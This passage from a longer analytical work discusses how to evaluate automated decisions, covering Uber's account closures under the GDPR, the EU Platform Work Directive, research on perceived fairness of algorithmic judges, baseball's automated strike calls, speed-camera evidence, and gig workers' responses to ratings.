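Uber argued that the restriction on automated decisions did not cover drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud, because staff in a risk team in Kraków had reviewed their cases. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, noting that two employees had to agree on each closure. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or what qualifications they had, and that nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court considered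 the human involvement little more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions that Uber had to explain.

The court was right to put the burden of proof on Uber, since only Uber could say what its reviewers had done. It also did not accept a signature as proof of human review, and courts may have to take the same approach when an arbitrator signs an award drafted by AI. But the judges were deciding whether the GDPR applied, not whether the drivers had committed fraud. A company could probably pass the same test by documenting its training and telephoning each driver, and still close the wrong accounts.

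The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so the requirement does not depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and those people need the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The directive also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate the systems' effects. If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing the system if necessary.

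These rules cover four of the five conditions for real review fairly directly. They address the fifth, time, only by requiring enough staff, so a platform might claim to comply even if its reviewers spent thirty seconds on each account.

A directive takes effect mainly through national law. In a country that missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company such as Uber until the national parliament acts. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but the case may take years. Meanwhile, the driver can still use the GDPR, which applies directly, and make the argument that succeeded in Amsterdam.

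National laws can also be stricter than the directive. A parliament could require platforms to record how long each reviewer spent on a case and what evidence they opened. It could also require platforms to test reviewers on closed cases that the system was known to have got wrong, and to give the results to the workers' representatives.

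## Perceived fairness and effects on behaviour

A driver whose account has been closed may feel better on hearing that a staff member reviewed the case, even if the review took thirty seconds. A procedure's actual fairness is separate from whether people think it is fair, and neither determines whether it achieves the rule's purpose. Fresno's smart meters, for instance, saved water, but residents complained so much that the city gave them up.

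### Tyler's account of procedural justice

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people obey the law largely because they regard the authorities as legitimate, and that this depends heavily on how the authorities treat them. He and later researchers usually describe fair treatment in four parts:

- voice: people can give their side before the decision
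- neutrality: the decision-maker applies the rules consistently and without bias
- respect: officials are polite and take people's rights seriously
- trustworthy motives: the authority seems to want to do right by the people it deals with

Speed cameras are neutral in that they treat every car alike. But drivers can't give their side before the notice arrives, and a form letter conveys little respect. Whether drivers trust the motives for using cameras depends on what they believe about the revenue from fines.

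Tyler's evidence came from telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for their fear of getting caught. But people were describing their own conduct, and a third factor, such as a settled life, could lead them both to behave well and to think well of the police. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and concluded that nobody had yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey.

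Field experiments have given conflicting results even on drivers' opinions of the police. In Queensland, police followed a short script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, explaining the test and inviting drivers' views. Drivers who got the script thought better of the police. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' opinions got slightly worse.

People value the chance to speak even when it cannot affect the result. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, participants who could speak only after the decision had been made rated the procedure as fairer than those who could not speak at all. An authority could therefore improve its fairness ratings by inviting comments that it does not read, as long as people did not find out.

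### A day in robot court

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans to read a story in which a man receives an unfavourable legal decision. He is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera in arbitration, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

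On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.31. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail scenario, the gap was 0.58 points, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29, and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30.

Together, those two gains roughly equal the gap, so an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly scored about the same as a human judge who did neither. A human judge who did both still scored higher. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. This helped about as much as a hearing before a person, which is surprising if the point of a hearing is to be understood by another human.

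Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of each decision-maker. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained about 29 per cent of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness 27 per cent. Doubts about whether it understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and doubts about whether he had a voice only 2 per cent. If that is right, the gap should shrink as people come to believe that machines decide well. The percentages are less certain than the gap, though, because the researchers assigned the decision-maker at random but could not assign beliefs. Someone who dislikes algorithms may call them both inaccurate and unfair without the first opinion causing the second.

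The type of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants rated the human arbitrator who refused the refund about 3.6 on average, and the algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence about 4.4. The stories differ in too many ways to show why, but people may distrust private arbitration whoever conducts it. If so, having a human sign the award might not help a company win acceptance for an AI arbitrator.

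In the experiments, run in 2020 and 2021 before most people had talked to a capable language model, describing a judge as an algorithm lowered the ratings. The participants were reading about a stranger. A defendant in a real court might care more about voice than someone who spent five minutes reading about John Smith.

### A brief human review closes the gap

Most proposals for AI in court keep a person in charge, so later experiments tested that arrangement. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision was made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. The fairness gap disappeared when a human decided after seeing the recommendation, even if they scrutinised it very little. An earlier version, presented at an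 Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics seminar (ACLE, 2025), compared thorough and brief reviews and found that a brief review was enough to remove the gap. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated such mixed decisions much like human ones.

This helps a court that wants public acceptance, but it makes public acceptance a less reliable way to judge the court. The Amsterdam appeal judges refused to count Uber's reviewers as real human involvement without knowing what they had done, while the participants in these experiments apparently needed to know much less. The 2026 study uses the term "human-washing" for the danger that a nominal human check will make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

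The result also varied by group. Human review closed the gap completely for white participants and for conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants saw a smaller gap between robot and human courts even without human review. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. People who expect human judges to treat them badly have less reason to be reassured by human review, which may explain these differences, though none of the studies establishes this. Most members of the public will never face a bail hearing, so an evaluator should report results for each group separately as well as any overall average.

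Most of this research comes from rich countries. In Kenya, Brian Flanagan and colleagues ran a nationally representative survey, summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*, and found that people considered an AI law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's. Because a clerk only advises, that result fits the experiments in which a person made the final decision.

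### What a letter of refusal should contain

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how giving reasons for a decision affects its perceived fairness. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters announcing three official decisions. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a child's daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated, and gave one of four kinds of reason or none.

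In the daycare case, the least specific letters stated only that the office had followed "the applicable regulations". Slightly more specific letters listed the general criteria. The most specific letters applied the criteria to the mother's own case, either by giving the cause (the centres she chose had no places) or by explaining what would have changed the result (choosing centres further away). The table shows how fair people thought each decision was, compared with a human decision without reasons.

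| Reason given in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The specific cause | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Giving specific reasons cut the gap in scores between human and automated decisions from 0.58 to about 0.2. An automated decision with a specific reason also scored well above a human decision with none, so an office that sends unexplained refusals could gain more from adding specific reasons to its letters than from keeping staff to make the decisions.

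The EU Court of Justice has suggested that companies explain how different data would have changed a result. Overall, participants thought letters that included this kind of explanation were about as fair as letters that simply gave the cause. In the daycare case they thought the letter with this explanation was less fair, perhaps because it seemed to blame the mother for wanting a centre within walking distance.

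The sentence in the second row of the table gives the applicant no information, because every office claims to follow the applicable regulations. It still raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, and for human decisions on the master's course it did as well as a specific reason. Participants also could not check whether any reason was true. A letter that confidently gave the wrong cause would presumably have scored as well as an honest one, and it would have led the applicant to appeal on the wrong ground.

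### Choosing who punishes you

The participants in all these studies had nothing at stake. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) had people play for money. Four players each received 200 points and chose how many to pay into a shared project. Each player then received half of the total paid in, so paying in helped the group but cost the individual. Anyone who paid in less than 200 was punished, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player would do it.

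One version had two scales of punishment. A player who had paid in 100 points would lose either 95 or 150, a difference worth about €2. The computer picked a scale at random, while the human punisher chose one. Players who had seriously broken the rule preferred the computer when they did not know how severe the punishment would be, which makes sense if they expected a person to be angry with them.

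Afterwards, players rated human and computer punishments as about equally fair, except that they thought the milder scale was fairer when a person chose it than when the computer did. They seem to have given the person credit for deciding to be lenient, which the computer had not done. Drivers may likewise see a camera as less fair than an officer who sometimes lets people off, even if the authority sets the camera's threshold to be just as lenient. But the computer in this experiment chose at random, so the result may not apply to a system that weighs the facts of a case.

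### The survey and the ten-second film

In 2024 MLB asked players, coaches and fans how the game should call balls and strikes, decisions these groups care about a great deal. Wang and colleagues obtained the results from the league.

| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire, with challenges to ABS | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire alone | 38% | 30% |
| ABS on every pitch | 8% | 23% |

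Fans were almost three times as likely as players to want full automation, but more fans preferred the umpire alone to full automation. If accuracy were all that mattered, full automation should have been the most popular option. The survey took place two years before ABS reached regular major league games, and the published results omit the number of respondents. People's preferences may also depend on enjoyment as much as fairness. For example, a fan can find challenges exciting and still think it unfair that a team may run out of them.

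Umpires' views are less clear. Several league executives told the researchers that some umpires would prefer full automation because it would spare them having their calls examined in front of the crowd. The system that allows calls to be examined this way best preserves umpires' role, but it also exposes their mistakes.

When a player challenges a call, the stadium screen shows a roughly ten-second animation. It starts from the umpire's viewpoint, circles the pitch and ends with a close-up of the ball beside the edge of the zone. If the pitch was a ball, the screen also shows how far it missed the zone. Fans who had seen no official performance figures told Wang and colleagues that the system was "99% accurate" or had a "very slim" margin of error, citing the animation. One said it could show a single seam clipping the zone. But a baseball's seams are raised by much less than the system's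 median error of 0.17 inches, so the system cannot reliably detect whether a seam clipped the zone.

The researchers found these eleven fans through their own contacts, so the interviews show how some people justify their trust, but not how common that trust is or whether the animation caused it. MLB could test the animation's effect by showing randomly chosen fans the same calls with the current animation, with a blurred edge showing the likely error, or with only the word "strike", and asking how accurate they think the system is.

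### Would evaluation by experience reward a good display?

Wang and colleagues propose judging a system by how people experience it. The animation suggests a danger in this, because a company could raise its score by improving the graphics. Chen and colleagues raise the same worry about courts. They imagine long hearings that never change the machine's decision and soothing explanations that are false.

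People can reliably report whether a letter made sense, whether anyone answered their question and how long they went without pay, but they are poorly placed to know whether a sensor was right or whether a reviewer opened the file. The players who objected to the 2019 strike zone knew from long practice which curveballs umpires called strikes, whereas the fans who praised the animation had no comparable knowledge of where the ball went.

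An authority could also test its questionnaire before relying on it. It could make the procedure worse in a way that matters, for instance by cutting the review time in a simulated case from ten minutes to thirty seconds, and see whether the ratings fall. In the experiments on human review, a brief check raised the ratings as much as a thorough one. A questionnaire that gives similar ratings to both cannot detect a sham review, however many people fill it in.

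### Do speed cameras prevent crashes?

Speed limits are meant to prevent deaths and injuries, and cameras have a strong record of doing so. Cecilia Wilson and colleagues, in *Speed Cameras for the Prevention of Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths* (2010), reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical and public health evidence. All 28 studies that counted crashes found fewer near cameras after the cameras were introduced. The reductions ranged from 8 to 49 per cent for all crashes and from 11 to 44 per cent for crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The reviewers judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best.

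Comparing crashes before and after cameras are installed can exaggerate their benefit, because authorities tend to put cameras where many crashes have recently happened. Suppose 100 stretches of road are equally dangerous and average four crashes a year each. By chance, about 11 of them will have seven or more crashes in a given year, and those 11 will average nearly eight. If the council puts cameras there, their average will probably fall to about four the next year, a drop of almost half, even if the cameras do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

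Better studies subtract the change at similar places without cameras:

effect of cameras = change at camera sites − change at comparison sites

If crashes fall by 30 per cent at the camera sites and by 20 per cent at comparison sites with equally bad recent records, the cameras account for about 10 percentage points of the fall. This subtraction corrects for bad luck in the earlier period only if the comparison sites had the same bad luck.

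Cheng Keat Tang used detailed records of crashes and camera locations across Great Britain for *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017). He estimated that another 1,000 cameras would prevent about 1,130 collisions and save 190 lives a year. The effect faded with distance from the camera, and there were signs of more collisions further away, which would be consistent with some drivers braking for the camera and then speeding up. An evaluation that counted only crashes within a few hundred metres would miss any such increase.

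Red-light cameras can reduce violations without making a junction safer. Houston, Texas, had to switch its cameras off after a referendum, and Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied the effects in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020). They found that the cameras had reduced collisions between crossing cars but increased other kinds, such as those caused by drivers braking suddenly at an amber light. They found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries. Because voters removed all the cameras at once, the result does not depend on which ones the city would have chosen to keep.

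Some of a camera's effect comes from what drivers expect. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2025), in *Perceptions of Justice*, described two offences, leaving dog waste on a public road and lighting a fire in a dry area, and gave either an AI or a human judge the power to set the same punishment. People thought the AI's punishment would deter offenders more, but when the two offences were analysed separately, the difference was significant only for the dog waste. The survey measured how people expected others to behave, and crash records are much better evidence of deterrence.

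### Who pays the fines

Chicago has one of the largest camera programmes in the United States. ProPublica reported in *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* (2022) that households in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic postal areas received tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas between 2015 and 2019. A University of Illinois Chicago study for the city found a similar inequality. It also estimated that the speed cameras reduced fatal and severe crashes near them by 15 per cent, although some cameras made no measurable difference.

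*The Racial Composition of Road Users, Traffic Citations, and Police Stops* (2024), by Wenfei Xu and colleagues, seems at first to contradict ProPublica. The researchers used phone location data to estimate who was driving on each Chicago street. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of camera tickets but accounted for about 70 per cent of police stops.

The findings are compatible because they use different denominators. ProPublica counted tickets per household, while Xu and colleagues compared tickets with the drivers who passed. A camera can treat passing drivers almost equally while residents of some areas still get more tickets, because they drive more often on wide, fast roads where speeding is easy. Xu and colleagues' study is the better evidence for premise 3, which compares the system with the people it replaces, and it favours the cameras. ProPublica's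 analysis is better evidence of the programme's burden on each community. It also suggests a remedy outside the camera programme, which is to rebuild the roads so that people drive more slowly.

A flat fine is a greater burden on people with less money, even if everyone speeds equally often. A £100 penalty is a quarter of the weekly pay of someone who takes home £400 a week, and a twentieth for someone who takes home £2,000. In Chicago an unpaid ticket doubles, so a driver who cannot pay $100 in time owes $200. Finland partly avoids this problem by basing fines for serious speeding on income.

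### Revenue

Fines also give the authority an income, so drivers doubt its motives, as they did before cameras were introduced. Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found in *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (2009) that police in North Carolina counties issued more traffic tickets in the year after local revenue fell, but did not issue fewer after it rose. Safety alone does not easily explain this pattern, though they could not observe what officers or sheriffs intended.

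When a speed camera deters speeding, it also brings in less money from fines. New York City's transport department says that speeding at its fixed cameras has fallen by 94 per cent on average. A city that depended on the fines would be tempted to lower the speed threshold or put cameras on roads where drivers still speed.

In March 2021 Chicago lowered its speed-camera threshold from 10 mph over the limit to 6, with a $35 fine for drivers newly included. The mayor defended the change on safety grounds, but it was part of a budget that had to close a large deficit, so safety and revenue may both have been real motives. The city's inspector general had found a more troubling case in 2014, when Chicago began accepting red-light violations after amber lights that lasted slightly under three seconds, the previous minimum. This produced about 77,000 extra tickets worth $7.7 million.

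Evaluators can test indirectly for a revenue motive by checking whether cameras stand where people get hurt, whether the authority changes thresholds when its budget is short, and whether it removes cameras that raise money without reducing crashes. Sending the fines to a central treasury weakens the local authority's incentive to use cameras for revenue, but may also leave it without funds to maintain them.

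### What ABS changed in 2026

ABS directly altered few walks and strikeouts in its first season. The clearest cases come when the batter has three balls and two strikes, because a successful challenge then always turns a strikeout into a walk or the reverse. In the early-season figures from Baseball Reference, players won about 156 such challenges. Those figures cover roughly 1,000 games, estimated from the season's average rate of challenges, so one of these reversals happened every six or seven games. A typical game has more than 20 walks and strikeouts. Challenges earlier in the count also matter, since a pitcher who is behind may have to throw a pitch that is easier to hit, but these figures cannot measure that effect.

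The indirect effects were probably larger. Clemens found that umpires themselves called a smaller zone, and in MLB's tests a smaller zone had meant fewer strikeouts and more walks. Batters may also have started swinging at fewer borderline pitches because they could challenge a bad call, which would raise walks even if umpires had changed nothing.

Season totals cannot separate these explanations, because every team adopted ABS on the same day and no comparable league went without it. Pitchers, the weather and the ball also change from year to year. The minor leagues offered a better test in 2023, when the highest level used full automation for the first half of each week and challenges for the second. The same teams played under both systems within days of each other, so a consistent difference in walks would be much easier to attribute to the format, although tired pitchers late in the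 week could account for some of it.

Catchers still have good reason to frame pitches. Lee and colleagues' figures show that batters leave about 70 per cent or more of clearly wrong strikes unchallenged, so a catcher who fools the umpire usually keeps the strike. Some people in baseball told Wang and colleagues or the press that framing might become more valuable, because a good catcher could now also fool the batter and discourage a challenge. Catchers now also have to judge when the umpire is wrong. TSN's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026) reports that teams learned when to use their appeals, so a club may now choose a catcher partly for that judgement.

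Tennis officials also adjusted their calls under Hawk-Eye. Some tournaments introduced reviews before others, so researchers could compare tournaments with and without them, which they can't do in major league baseball.

### Working to keep the account open

Ride-hailing drivers who fear losing their accounts have reason to change how they work, and some of those changes help passengers. In *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (2019), Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar used data from phone sensors to measure how smoothly and safely people drove for Uber. Drivers on UberX, its ordinary service, drove better than taxi drivers who took trips through the same app. They also responded when Uber notified them that their rating had fallen below a threshold. Giving drivers information about their past driving led them to drive better, especially the worst drivers.

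The comparison with taxi drivers cannot isolate the effect of ratings, because different people choose the two jobs. A change in the same person's driving after a notification is stronger evidence. However, a driver who has just had an unusually bad week would probably improve a little anyway, for the same reason that crashes fall at newly chosen camera sites.

Drivers also adapt in ways that the sensors do not record. In *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers' online forums and interviewed drivers. They describe drivers offering water and phone chargers, and managing their mood and conversation to please passengers. Drivers pay for the water themselves and earn nothing extra for staying cheerful with a rude passenger. This evidence can show that drivers do these things and what reasons they give, but not how many do them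 or whether their ratings rise as a result.

Pleasing the passenger can conflict with the rules the company says it is enforcing. Suppose five people want to get into a car with four passenger seats. A driver with an average rating of 4.9 can refuse and stay above a threshold of 4.6 even after a one-star rating. A driver just above the threshold may decide to take them. The rating system penalises a driver who obeys the safety rule, and if a driver breaks it, the company's records show a satisfied customer.

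When workers do not know what a system measures, they have to guess. Hatim Rahman studied a large online marketplace for freelance work that had replaced a simple average of clients' ratings with a secret formula. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), he found that some workers tried different kinds of contract to see what raised their scores, while others became cautious and avoided new clients, or moved work off the platform. Their reactions depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their scores had fallen. The company kept the formula secret to stop people from gaming it, which may have worked to some extent, but the secrecy also led honest workers to turn down jobs they could have done well.
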